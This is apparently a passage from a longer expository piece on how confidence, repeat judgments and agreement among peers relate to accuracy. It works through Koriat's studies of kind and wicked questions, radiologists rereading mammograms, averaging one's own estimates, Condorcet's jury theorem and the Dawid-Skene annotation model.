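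People with similar experience share much the same pool of considerations, but nobody can bring all of them to mind at once. A judge therefore draws a small sample, which Koriat provisionally puts at about seven, and gives the answer that most of the sample favours. The more the sampled considerations agree, the more confident the judge feels, so the judge feels certain if all seven favour the same answer but feels they are guessing if the split is four to three. Koriat calls this agreement self-consistency, although it arises within a single attempt at a question, not across separate occasions.

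Suppose a share *p* of the pool favours the leading answer, and the judge draws an odd number *n* of considerations independently. The chance that the judge gives the leading answer is the chance that it wins more than half the votes:

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up over every *k* greater than *n*/2,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* considerations out of *n*. In Koriat's example, 70 per cent of the pool favours one answer and the judge draws seven considerations. The chances of four, five, six and seven votes for that answer are 0.227, 0.318, 0.247 and 0.082, which add up to 0.87. A 70 per cent lead in the pool thus becomes an 87 per cent lead in the answers.

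The 87 per cent measures popularity, as the share of people in a crowd who would give the leading answer. It also measures repetition, because one person who drew a fresh sample each time would give that answer 87 per cent of the time. Confidence rises with both, because a lopsided pool produces lopsided samples. The following figures come from the formula, with seven considerations in each sample.

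| Share of the pool favouring the leading answer | People who give the leading answer | Chance that a person gives the same answer twice | Average votes (of 7) for the leading answer, among those who give it | Average votes (of 7) for the other answer, among those who give it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 71% | 59% | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| 70% | 87% | 78% | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 97% | 94% | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| 90% | 99.7% | 99% | 6.3 | 4.1 |

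The model's most distinctive prediction, shown in the last two columns, is that people who choose the popular answer to a question should be more confident than people who don't. Someone who gives the unpopular answer has drawn an unusual sample of considerations, and such samples are rarely unanimous. If 70 per cent of the pool favours the leading answer, a judge has a 33 per cent chance of drawing six or seven considerations for that answer, but only a 0.4 per cent chance of drawing six or seven for the other. Likewise, a person who wavers between answers should be more confident when giving their usual one.

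The calculation doesn't take into account which answer is correct. If most of what people know about Australia points to Sydney as the capital, rather than Canberra, then Sydney will be a popular answer, and people will repeat it and feel sure of it. Koriat sees this as the same kind of confidence people have that Paris is the capital of France.

### Repeated tests

The 1976 word-matching data fit the prediction about popular answers. On a confidence scale from 1 to 4, people averaged 2.53 when they chose the more popular match and 2.31 when they chose the less popular one. The difference is not large, but it is consistent. People were more confident when they chose the more popular match on 71 of the 85 pairs.

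If one person's attempts resemble a crowd's votes, they should show the same pattern. In 1981 three students matched 84 of the word pairs 20 times each, filling out one booklet a day when they could. Koriat used word matching because people are less likely to remember such guesses than answers to factual questions. Each student was more confident about the pairs she matched more consistently, with correlations of 0.50, 0.44 and 0.79. When a student didn't choose her usual match, her confidence was about 2 to 6 percentage points lower. Her confidence the first time also predicted how often she would make the same match the next 19 times.

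Nobody taking part in a word-matching task can know the answer, so Koriat asked 41 psychology students 105 two-choice general-knowledge questions, chosen to include many deceptive ones. The students rated their confidence from 50 to 100 per cent, then answered everything again after a short break. A question counted as kind if at least 28 of the 41 students got it right, and as wicked if at least 28 got it wrong.

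| | Kind questions (35) | Split questions (57) | Wicked questions (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | about 80% | 52.6% | 22.9% |
| Answers repeated on the second test | 89.8% | 79.5% | 83.7% |
| Correlation between confidence and correctness | +0.47 | +0.04 | −0.24 |
| Correlation between time taken and correctness | −0.26 | +0.01 | +0.20 |

The correlations are based on pairs of answers by the same student, one right and one wrong. A correlation of +0.47 means that students were more confident in the right answer in about 73 per cent of the pairs where their confidence differed. At −0.24, the figure was only 38 per cent. Like their more confident answers, the students' quicker answers tended to be right on kind questions and wrong on wicked ones.

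The row on repetition is the biggest problem for using self-consistency in place of an answer key. Students repeated their answers to wicked questions more often than their answers to split questions, even though they were right less than half as often on the wicked ones. On wicked questions, they were also more likely to repeat a wrong answer than a correct one.

Across all the questions, the answers students repeated also tended to be confident and popular. Koriat found that students repeated 95 per cent of the answers in which they had above-median confidence, against 74 per cent of the rest. On average, 60 per cent of the other students had given the same answer when a student went on to repeat it, compared with 50 per cent when the student went on to change it.

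In two visual tasks that Koriat tested, confidence did not help people catch their own habitual mistakes. In one task, 39 people decided which of two irregular lines was longer, and in the other, 41 people decided which of two shapes was larger. Each task had 40 pairs, and everyone judged every pair five times. Koriat then sorted the pairs separately for each person, according to whether that person was usually right or usually wrong. In both groups of pairs, people were more confident when they gave their usual answer, so on the pairs they usually got wrong, they were more confident in their mistakes than in their occasional correct answers. When people bet money on such comparisons, they lost money on pairs that usually drew wrong answers, because they staked more on their wrong answers.

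Koriat and Adiv found the same pattern in opinions. They asked people several times over two days whether they agreed with statements such as "Every problem has a solution", or whether they favoured things such as capital punishment. People were more confident when they gave their own usual response, and also when they gave the response most others gave. Correctness cannot explain this, because most of these items have no agreed correct answer.

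### Where the model fits badly

The general-knowledge results fit the model less well for unpopular answers. If everyone drew afresh from the same pool each time, a student who gave the less popular answer would usually switch on the second test, because the pool favours the other one. But students repeated 77.1 per cent of their less popular answers, not far below the 86.4 per cent for popular ones. Either their pools differed considerably or they remembered their answers from before the break. Memory probably played a large part, because the second test followed so soon. It may also explain some of the gap between 95 and 74 per cent, if people remember the answers they felt sure about better than their guesses.

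Koriat changed the theory after a second of its predictions failed. In the model, a more lopsided pool raises confidence in the leading answer and slightly lowers confidence in the other, so the two confidence levels should be negatively correlated across questions, at about −0.85. The actual correlations were positive, at 0.60 for word matching and 0.69 for general knowledge. Some questions make people confident whichever answer they choose. Koriat attributes this to how much information a question brings to mind, so that people feel surer about a familiar topic even if what they know about it is inconclusive. People can therefore be confident in an unpopular answer or unsure of a popular one. Across the general-knowledge questions, an answer's popularity accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in people's confidence in it (a correlation of 0.51).

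Correctness may also affect confidence independently of popularity. Koriat matched the 13 wicked questions with 13 kind ones that had majorities of about the same size. The popular answer's advantage in confidence was 15.8 percentage points on the kind questions but only 4.8 on the wicked ones, whereas it should have been the same in both sets if only popularity mattered. One likely reason is that some people who get a wicked question right actually know the answer. In *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, Koriat recalls a participant who said afterwards that he knew Canberra was the capital because he had lived there for most of his life, so he probably didn't need to take a vote among seven considerations.

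Other theories of confidence can explain many of the same results. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting proposed in 1991 that people choosing between two answers try one cue after another until they find one that favors one answer. Someone asked which of two cities is larger might consider which has a famous football team. Their confidence is then how reliable they believe that cue to be. Koriat objects that this doesn't explain why people who choose the popular answer are more confident than people who choose the other. But Koriat also concedes that earlier theories could easily be adapted to predict this, so the experiments don't establish that the mechanism is a vote among considerations.

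Two more theories come from research on memory. William Brewer and Cristina Sampaio asked people to remember sentences such as "The hungry python caught the mouse", which many later misremembered as "The hungry python ate the mouse". They think people judge a memory by signs such as vividness, familiarity or completeness, which a false memory can also have. Henry Roediger and Andrew DeSoto studied people who "recognised" words that had not been on a list but were closely related to words that had. They attribute people's confidence in these errors to the many features the new words share with the remembered ones.

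The results count against the older idea that people can directly sense whether a memory is sound, since if they could, they shouldn't be more confident in wrong answers to wicked questions than in right ones. The results don't rule out that confidence comes from the strength of a memory, because a strong memory can be false. As Koriat points out, the three newer accounts of these reversals (Koriat's own, Brewer and Sampaio's, and Roediger and DeSoto's) all imply that people are more confident in an answer the more likely they are to choose it, so an employer who wants to know whether confidence is independent evidence doesn't have to decide between them.

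Social pressure is a rival explanation. John Bassili found in 2003 that people express minority opinions more slowly than majority ones, and suggested that they hesitate because they want to conform. This may well be true of opinions, but Koriat found the same slowness when people gave unpopular answers about the lengths of lines, where there was little pressure to conform, and when they gave answers that differed from their own usual ones.

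### Confidence as a forecast of one's own answers

Koriat (2024) argues in *Subjective Confidence as a Monitor of the Replicability of the Response* that people's confidence in a choice tracks how likely they are to make it again, even though they mean it as a judgment of how likely they are to be right. In ten studies of choices between two options, confidence predicted whether the same person would repeat a choice and whether other people would make it. This held whether or not the choices had correct answers. When they did, repeatability statistically accounted for the link between confidence and accuracy, even where greater confidence went with more errors.

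It seems well established that confidence predicts repetition. It is harder to show that confidence is in some sense an estimate of repetition, because strong evidence for an answer, even if misleading, would make a judge both confident now and likely to repeat the answer later. Koriat's earlier comparison of confidence with several standards does not settle the question. On 36 general-knowledge questions, people's confidence was 12.4 percentage points higher than their accuracy and 12.8 points lower than the share of answers they repeated, so it was about equally far from both. However, memory had probably raised the repetition figure.

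Koriat uses the same idea to explain overconfidence. On this account, people base their confidence on reliability, but researchers compare it with validity, and reliability is "practically always higher than validity". This claim is too strong if both are measured as percentages. By the earlier retest formula, a judge with a 10 per cent chance of error on every case changes 18 per cent of their answers, so they are right 90 per cent of the time but consistent only 82 per cent of the time. Consistency exceeds accuracy only when enough of the errors recur, as they do on wicked cases.

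A later experiment by Koriat shows how much this depends on the items. It gave 120 students 124 items from five tasks. Half the items were kind and half were wicked, with majorities of similar size in both sets. On the kind items, the students' average confidence was 70.0 per cent and they were right 68.6 per cent of the time. On the wicked items, their confidence was almost the same, at 69.8 per cent, but they were right only 31.0 per cent of the time.

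### How common wicked cases are

An obvious objection is that Koriat sought out trick questions. Gigerenzer and colleagues raised the same objection to overconfidence research in general. In their work, people got 52.9 per cent of informally chosen questions right, but 71.7 per cent of questions drawn at random from a defined subject. People were overconfident on the informally chosen questions but not on the random ones. The argument is that people have learned which cues to trust in everyday life, so the cues they rely on there usually lead them to the right answer.

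Koriat largely accepts this. Evolution and learning have adapted people to their surroundings, so the answer that most considerations favour is usually true, and trusting it is a useful habit that takes little effort. But Koriat argues that confidence then succeeds because of the cases people face, not because they have a general ability to detect their own errors. The results can be summarised as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has more confidence behind it than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.50 means that confidence doesn't help to tell them apart. This probability was 0.67 for questions drawn at random about the populations and areas of European countries. In the experiment with 120 students, it was 0.60 on kind items, 0.43 on wicked ones, and only 0.52 when the two were mixed equally.

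Wicked cases also occur when researchers have not selected for them. Koriat compiled 16 experiments, five of them by other researchers, in which people were more confident in correct answers on one group of items and in wrong answers on another. In three of the 16, people predicted which response most others would give to questions about preferences, social beliefs and attitudes. Koriat had not selected these questions to be deceptive, but most people predicted wrongly on 18 of the 170 questions.

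The proportion of wicked questions strongly affects how often repeated answers are correct, but a retest cannot reveal it. Suppose that, as in Koriat's example, the pool for every question is divided 70 to 30, and that a judge makes a fresh attempt each time. The judge repeats 78 per cent of their answers however many of the questions are wicked. About 88 per cent of the repeated answers are correct if one question in ten is wicked, 69 per cent if three in ten are, and 50 per cent if half are. The judge's average confidence and agreement with peers would be the same in all three cases.

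An employer therefore needs some other reason to think that most of the cases are kind. One reason might be that the judges learned their trade with prompt feedback on their mistakes, since the adaptation in Koriat's argument depends partly on such experience. Even then, the employer would not know which cases are wicked, and the usual ways of choosing answers to double-check may miss the worst of them. If 90 per cent of the considerations that come to mind favour a false answer, the formula implies that 99.7 per cent of judges will give that answer, so a reviewer who checks only hesitant, changed or disputed answers will almost never see it.

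## Choosing between conflicting answers by confidence

A radiologist who reads the same mammogram twice may recall the patient for more tests one time and clear her the other, and someone then has to choose between the decisions. If the radiologist recorded how confident she was each time, the obvious rule is to choose the decision she was more confident in. Whether this works depends on what her confidence indicates.

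### Calibration and resolution

Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches the share of their answers that are right. A well-calibrated judge who says "70 per cent" on many questions gets 70 per cent of them right. Resolution is how well confidence separates a judge's right answers from their wrong ones. A judge can have either without the other. In this example, two judges each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and get 70 right.

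| Judge | Stated confidence | Answers | Share right | Calibration | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 70% | 70% | 100 | 70% | Perfect | None |
| Overconfident | 100% | 50 | 90% | Poor | Good |
| | 90% | 50 | 50% | | |

Confidence can help choose between conflicting answers only if it has resolution, meaning that it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The judge who always says 70 per cent would be equally sure of both answers, so their confidence could not break the tie. The overconfident judge is right far less often than they claim, but their confidence could still help, because the answers they give with 100 per cent confidence are right much more often than those they give with 90.

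The Brier score, the most common overall score for confidence, can hide this. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The judge who always says 70 per cent scores 0.21. The overconfident judge scores 0.255, slightly worse than the 0.25 anyone would get by always saying 50 per cent. Ranking the two judges by Brier score would therefore favour the one who always says 70 per cent, even though confidence that never varies is useless for choosing between answers.

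Confidence can help choose between conflicting answers to a question only if it differs between the right and wrong answers to that question. Good resolution across a batch may not be enough. A judge who is sure about easy questions and unsure about hard ones has good resolution, but may feel equally sure of two conflicting answers to the same question.

Calibration matters when the two answers come from different people. If one colleague usually reports 95 per cent confidence and another 65, choosing the more confident answer usually means choosing the first colleague's. Resolution can also be negative, as it was on Koriat's wicked questions, where people were more confident in their wrong answers. Measuring calibration or resolution requires an answer key, so an employer without one has to rely on results from a similar task.

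### Scans that experts read twice

*How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* (Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues, 2022) tested the rule on two sets of medical images for which follow-up had established the correct diagnosis. For the first set, 102 radiologists each read 109 mammograms, decided whether to recall each woman, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Three to nine months later they read another batch, without knowing that it repeated 46 or 58 of the earlier cases. For the second set, 13 physicians, some of them chiropractors, looked for serious abnormalities in 300 X-rays of the lower spine and rated their confidence as high or low. They read all 300 again three months later.

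| | Mammograms | Spine X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated readings | 5,352 | 3,900 |
| Diagnoses changed (median reader) | 21% | 13% |
| Correct on first reading (median reader) | 72% | 86% |
| Correct on second reading (median reader) | 68% | 91% |

The earlier retest formula implies that readers' error rate can't exceed the share of diagnoses they change, provided they judge each case afresh and are never more likely to be wrong than right. The spine readers were within this limit, with errors on about 11 or 12 per cent of cases and changes on 13 per cent. The radiologists exceeded it, with errors on about 30 per cent and changes on only 21 per cent. Some of their mistakes must have recurred, most likely because some of the mammograms were wicked cases.

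The cases that divided the experts were also the ones on which individual experts changed their minds. The model of sampled considerations predicts this, because a pool of considerations that divides a group of experts also makes each expert waver. Litvinova and colleagues found this pattern whether or not the majority was right, although the evidence was thin for spine cases where the majority was wrong. Experts were also less confident about the cases that divided their colleagues, and the less confident they were, the more often they changed their minds.

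Reversal rates varied much more between cases than between readers. A retest score therefore depends a good deal on the batch, so an employer who compares two annotators' self-consistency on different batches may mostly be measuring the difference between the batches.

In the earlier example, 70 per cent of the considerations favour one diagnosis and a reader draws seven. When the reader's two diagnoses conflict, the model predicts that choosing the more confident one, and tossing a coin if confidence is tied, will yield the favoured diagnosis 79 per cent of the time. The rule should therefore be right that often on a kind case, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss alone, but only 21 per cent of the time on an equally lopsided wicked case.

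As expected, taking the more confident of a reader's two conflicting diagnoses was more accurate than keeping the first on kind cases, which here meant cases that more than 60 per cent of readers got right. The expected harm did not appear on wicked cases, which fewer than 40 per cent got right; there the rule did about as well as keeping the first diagnosis. Compared with keeping the second diagnosis, the rule helped on kind mammograms but not on spine X-rays, presumably because the spine readers had improved by their second reading.

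Across all the conflicting diagnoses, the rule clearly beat choosing at random. Readers improved by an average of 0.76 standard deviations for mammograms and 0.81 for spine X-rays, where the standard deviation is how much the improvement varied between readers. With only 13 spine readers, the spine figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.19 to 1.46. These figures show that the rule helped most readers, but they don't measure how many diagnoses it corrected.

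Litvinova and colleagues suggest that the harm may have been absent because first and second readings differed in accuracy and confidence. Another possible explanation is that radiologists tend to feel surer when they clear a woman than when they recall her. Every repeated mammogram came from a woman who remained free of cancer for at least two years, so clearing her was always correct, and this tendency would make the rule favour the correct decision on every case, including the wicked ones. The same tendency would be dangerous in a batch that included cancers, and these data cannot show how many cancers the rule would miss. The spine X-rays did include 50 serious abnormalities, but they had fewer wicked cases, and a confidence scale with only "high" and "low" must often produce ties.

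Litvinova and colleagues advise relying on the more confident of an expert's two diagnoses when nothing better is available, unless there is reason to think the experts perform below chance. They also suggest asking for a second reading only when the expert was unsure of the first, since confident diagnoses rarely change. This seems reasonable when false positives and false negatives are about equally harmful. A clinic that would much rather recall a healthy woman than miss a tumour might sensibly recall a patient if either reading was positive, however unsure the radiologist was.

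No way of choosing between two answers can do much about errors that the reader makes both times. A perfect rule would have prevented errors in about half of the 21 per cent of cases on which the radiologists contradicted themselves, but they would still have been wrong on about one mammogram in five.

### The surer of two people

The same rule can settle disagreements between two people. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) had pairs of people decide which of two briefly shown displays contained an odd item. Each person decided alone, and the partners talked it over if they disagreed. When partners were about equally good at seeing the odd item, the pair did better than its better member did alone. Very unequal pairs did worse than their better member. The researchers proposed that partners tell each other how confident they are. If so, an unequal pair would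 lose accuracy whenever the weaker partner sounded as sure as the stronger one.

*When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) studied pairs whose members did not talk to each other. In "maximum-confidence slating", people answer alone, a researcher pairs them up afterwards, and the more confident partner's answer to each question becomes the pair's answer. Koriat first adjusted everyone's confidence ratings to have the same average and spread, so that a habitually confident person would not win every disagreement. He applied the rule to the odd-item task with 38 people and to his earlier experiments with lines and shapes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

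| Task | Better partner | Worse partner | Surer partner on each item | Less sure partner on each item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd item | 67.8 | 67.0 | 69.9 | 64.9 |
| Lines, kind pairs | 81.6 | 80.6 | 85.0 | 77.1 |
| Lines, wicked pairs | 25.0 | 26.3 | 17.1 | 34.2 |
| Shapes, kind pairs | 83.3 | 84.6 | 86.7 | 81.3 |
| Shapes, wicked pairs | 28.1 | 24.1 | 22.5 | 29.7 |

("Better" and "worse" refer to a partner's overall score, so the worse partner sometimes did better on one kind of item.)

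On the odd-item task, taking the more confident partner's answer on each trial was more accurate than the better partner alone in 18 of the 19 pairs. Adding a third person raised accuracy to 71.9 per cent. Koriat got the same result when people compared the areas and populations of European countries. The advantage is modest, though. Two independent judges as accurate as these partners would disagree on about 44 per cent of equally difficult trials. If these partners disagreed that often, the more confident one was right in only about 56 per cent of the disagreements.

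On wicked items, as Koriat had predicted, taking the more confident partner's answer to each item was less accurate than relying on either partner alone. The best policy would have been to follow whoever was less confident. Koriat also found this reversal with general-knowledge questions.

Whether the rule helps therefore depends on how common wicked items are. Averaged over lines and shapes, following the surer partner rather than a random one raised accuracy by about 3.3 percentage points on kind items and lowered it by about 6.0 on wicked ones. At those rates, the rule does worse than picking at random once slightly more than a third of the items are wicked.

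Koriat then tried the rule on individuals. Fifty students judged the lines and shapes twice, a week apart. On kind items, the more confident of a student's two answers was right 82.5 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 81.2 per cent across the two sessions. On wicked items, the figures were 24.1 and 25.0 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The effects were weaker because a person's second answer resembles the first. One student's two decisions correlated at 0.63, whereas partners' decisions correlated at 0.02. Koriat could barely detect the rule's harm within individuals even on items he had chosen to be deceptive, so its absence from the medical data is less surprising.

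### Averaging one's own estimates

Numerical answers can be averaged, so there is no need to choose between them. In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people general-knowledge questions and then, without warning, asked for a second, different guess at each. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone.

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, use an example to explain why averaging two estimates can be more accurate than picking one at random. Suppose the true value is 100 and the estimates are 110 and 120. Their average is off by 15, and so, on average, is a random pick. But if the estimates are 110 and 80, they lie on opposite sides of the truth. A random pick is still off by 15 on average, while the average of the two, 95, is off by only 5. When the second estimate falls on the opposite side of the truth from the first,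 averaging improves on the first even if the second is considerably worse, as long as it is less than three times as far off.

With squared errors, one can calculate the benefit without knowing the truth. If the two estimates have errors *a* and *b*, then

((*a* + *b*)/2)² = (*a*² + *b*²)/2 − ((*a* − *b*)/2)².

The left side is the squared error of the average. The first term on the right is the expected squared error of an estimate picked at random. The last term is how much averaging reduces that error, and it depends only on the distance between the estimates, because the true value cancels out of *a* − *b*. Estimates of 110 and 80 differ by 30, so averaging them reduces the expected squared error by 15², or 225, whatever the true value is.

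Averaging a judge's answers is therefore more useful when those answers differ. Suppose the earlier Judge A, whose error was all noise, and Judge B, whose error was mostly bias, each average two independent estimates. A's mean squared error falls from 100 to 50, but B's falls only from 148 to 146. Averaging helps A more, even though A would look worse on a retest, and it would not help a judge who always gave the same wrong number.

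The clearest comparison between asking the same person again and asking someone else comes from guessing competitions in Dutch casinos, which van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analysed in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*. Between 2013 and 2015, visitors guessed how many small objects filled a giant champagne glass, for a prize of €100,000 each year. They made about 1.2 million guesses, and some 60,000 people a year guessed more than once. In every year, the average of a person's first two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. But averaging five or even ten guesses from one person was less accurate than averaging single guesses from two people.

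To see why, divide the error in a guess into a bias that everyone shares, a personal bias that differs from one person to the next, and noise. Endless guesses by one person remove only the noise, which leaves a mean squared error of

shared bias² + personal bias²,

where personal bias stands for its standard deviation across people. Averaging one guess from each of *T* people reduces both the personal biases and the noise, which leaves

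shared bias² + (personal bias² + noise²)/*T*.

Endless guesses by one person are worth as much as guesses from *T* people when *T* = 1 + noise²/personal bias². After van Dolder and van den Assem removed the effect of people learning as they went, the squared personal bias was about twice the squared noise, so *T* was about 1.5. Even with learning included, *T* was at most about 2.

The same ratio implies that a retest would have missed about two-thirds of the error variance between guesses in this task, because that share was personal bias and only the remaining third was noise. A retest would also have missed the bias that everyone shared, which asking more people would not have removed.

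Waiting between guesses seems to help, though the evidence is mixed. In the casino data, averaging two guesses that a person entered at the same time reduced squared error by 16 to 18 per cent compared with a single guess. For guesses more than five weeks apart, the reduction was about 30 per cent. But people chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed from those who didn't. Vul and Pashler also found a larger benefit after three weeks, but van Dolder and van den Assem note that a preregistered replication did not.

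Herzog and Hertwig tried to get the benefit of averaging a person's two answers without a wait between them. They asked 101 students to date 40 historical events and then to date them again. Before the second attempt, some students had to assume that their first date was wrong and think of reasons why. For these students, averaging the two dates reduced the error by 4.1 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for students who just guessed again. Averaging with another student's date reduced it by 7.1 per cent. Herzog and Hertwig concluded that a person's second, contrary opinion is worth about half as much as someone else's opinion.

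This estimate depends heavily on how one measures the gain. The students who simply guessed again repeated their first date about 20 per cent of the time, and White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, point out that these zero gains pulled down the median improvement that Herzog and Hertwig had used. When White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging, it fell by 5.1 years in both groups, from about 131 to about 126, so thinking of reasons to doubt the first date added no further improvement. Neither method did much to make up for the students' poor knowledge of history. Because the events were spread evenly over four centuries, dating them all to 1700 would have given a median error of only about 100 years.

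In a later experiment, Herzog and Hertwig (2014), in *Think Twice and Then*, showed students their own two estimates and asked for a final one. The students were more likely to combine the estimates when these were far apart. When they did something else, such as choosing the estimate that seemed better, they were no more accurate than the simple average. Confidence can help to choose between two conflicting diagnoses, but these students showed no evident skill at picking the better of their own two estimates.

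Averaging is also useful for setting confidence. Suppose a judge says "yes" with 80 per cent confidence and later "no" with 60 per cent. The second answer amounts to 40 per cent confidence in "yes", so the average is 60 per cent. Taking the surer answer also gives "yes", but at 80 per cent. The two methods always give the same answer and differ only in the level of confidence.

The average of a person's two confidence ratings is usually better to report than the higher rating. In simulations by Litvinova, Herzog and colleagues in *How the “Wisdom of the Inner Crowd” Can Boost Accuracy*, averaging improved the Brier score on both kind and wicked items. Keeping the higher rating worked better than averaging only when people got an item right more than 60 per cent of the time, and it made the score worse on wicked items. In three experiments with real judges, averaging improved the score every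 time, while keeping the higher rating made it worse in every task but one, where it made no reliable difference. A clinic that follows a radiologist's more confident reading should therefore still record the doubt implied by her other reading.

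## What agreement with peers can show

A clinic that doubts one radiologist's reading can show the mammogram to others and go with the majority. In the late eighteenth century, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when this should help. His jury theorem concerns judges who answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with the same chance of being right. With 11 judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time. With 101 such judges, it is right about 98 per cent of the time.

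Condorcet's theorem also works in reverse. If each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote of 11 judges is right about 25 per cent of the time, and adding judges lowers that figure further. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) describes the result as resting "on a knife's edge".

Like a retest, the judges' agreement rate does not show whether they are right more or less than half the time. Two judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time agree on 52 per cent of cases (0.6² + 0.4²), and so do two who are each right 40 per cent of the time.

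Among radiologists, agreement with peers seems to be a sign of accuracy. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, combined several radiologists' independent readings of the same mammograms. Compared with single radiologists, a majority vote caught more cancers and recalled fewer healthy women. But the researchers could establish this only because they knew which women had cancer.

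### Working out accuracy from agreement

With three or more judges, agreement can reveal much more than which answer is popular. Suppose two judges have accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, make their mistakes independently, and are equally accurate whether the correct answer is yes or no. They agree on a share *a* of cases, where *a* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives

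2*a* − 1 = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1).

The left side is the pair's excess agreement, which is 0 if they agree half the time, as two people tossing coins would, and 1 if they always agree. Each bracket on the right is one judge's accuracy, rescaled to be 0 for a coin toss, 1 for a perfect judge and −1 for a judge who is always wrong.

A single pair gives one equation with two unknowns. If two judges agree on 74 per cent of cases, their excess agreement is 0.48, which could mean that they are right 90 and 80 per cent of the time, or 100 and 74. A third judge adds one unknown but two equations. Suppose the excess agreement is 0.48 for the first and second judges, 0.32 for the first and third, and 0.24 for the second and third. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the last cancels out everyone but the first judge:

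(2*p*₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

So 2*p*₁ − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8, which means the first judge is right either 90 or 10 per cent of the time. The other two judges are right 80 and 70 per cent of the time in the first case, and 20 and 30 per cent in the second.

Choosing between the two solutions requires assuming that the judges beat chance. This assumption is fairly weak, because the excess agreements are positive, so if any one of the three judges beats chance, the others do too. A manager could check it by giving the first judge ten gold items. Whether the judge gets most of them right will almost certainly distinguish 90 per cent accuracy from 10 per cent.

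However, the estimates can be quite imprecise. With only 100 labelled cases, the second and third judges could easily have agreed on 67 by luck instead of 62, which would have lowered the first judge's estimated accuracy from 90 to 84 per cent. If they had agreed on 57, that estimate would have exceeded 100 per cent.

When there are more than two possible answers, the mirror-image solution often disappears. Lehner (2015), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Automated Classification Systems Using Only Expert Ratings*, considers raters who all have the same accuracy *p* and who, when wrong, are equally likely to choose any of the wrong categories. With *N* categories, two raters agree on a share

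*a* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²/(*N* − 1).

If there are four categories and the raters agree half the time, the only possible accuracy is about 68 per cent. Raters who were always wrong would spread their answers evenly over the three wrong categories and so agree only a third of the time.

This reasoning fails if the wrong answers aren't scattered. Raters who are right 60 per cent of the time and scatter their errors evenly over three wrong categories agree on about 41 per cent of cases. Raters who are right only 50 per cent of the time but all make the same wrong choice when they err agree on 50 per cent. Lehner proves that higher accuracy guarantees higher expected agreement only if the raters behave as though they were all equally accurate on every case and made every possible mistake equally often. Hardly any real group meets that condition, though agreement may still be a useful guide if the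 group comes close.

Even an approximate calculation can be better than the common shortcut of treating the most senior judge's answers as correct. Walter and Irwig, who reviewed ways of estimating observers' errors without an error-free standard, warn that this shortcut biases the other observers' estimated error rates. For example, if a senior and a junior clinician are each right 90 per cent of the time and err independently, they agree on 82 per cent of yes-or-no cases. Scored against the senior's answers, the junior would appear to be right only 82 per cent of the time, and the senior 100 per cent.

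The bias is larger when the person being assessed is better than the standard. Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time would agree with an "expert" who is right 60 per cent of the time in only 58 per cent of cases. Lehner developed a correction for this bias to test automated classifiers that may be more accurate than the available experts. In simulations, it estimated the classifier's accuracy roughly correctly even when the experts were much worse, provided the assumptions about their errors were close to true.

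### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

The three-judge calculation assumes that each judge is equally accurate on both kinds of case, but many annotators aren't. For example, one who calls nearly everything offensive might catch almost every offensive comment but mislabel many acceptable ones. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a more general model, intended for patient records when nobody knew the true answer. It gives each judge a separate set of error rates for each true category and allows any number of categories and judges.

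If we knew the judges' error rates, we could work out the probable answers, and if we knew the answers, we could count the errors. The algorithm starts with a rough guess and alternates between the two:

1. Guess the answer to each case, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat these guesses as provisionally correct, and estimate each judge's error rates and how common each category is.
3. Use these estimates to calculate a new probability for each possible answer to each case.
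4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities as the guesses, until the figures stop changing.

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, by Passonneau and Carpenter, gives an example of how step 3 can lead to a different answer from the majority's. Adapted to online comments, the example has three annotators and a batch in which 20 per cent of comments are offensive.

| Annotator | Calls an offensive comment offensive | Calls an acceptable comment offensive | Label for this comment |
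|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | Offensive |
| B | 65% | 30% | Offensive |
| C | 90% | 20% | Acceptable |

A and B labelled the comment offensive, and C labelled it acceptable. The probability that a comment is offensive and receives these three labels is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. The probability that it is acceptable and receives them is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The comment therefore has only an 11 per cent chance of being offensive (0.00975 out of 0.08655), although two of the three annotators said it was.

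This is partly because offensive comments are rare in the batch. But even if half the comments were offensive, the chance would be only 34 per cent, because C rarely misses an offensive comment and A and B often flag inoffensive ones.

When judges are equally accurate on both kinds of case, the best way to combine their votes is to weight each vote by log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the judge's accuracy. Abramowitz and colleagues give the example of five experts who are right 60, 60, 60, 70 and 90 per cent of the time. The best expert's vote has a weight of 2.2 and the other four have a combined weight of about 2.1, so the group should always follow the best expert. The group is then right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for a simple majority.

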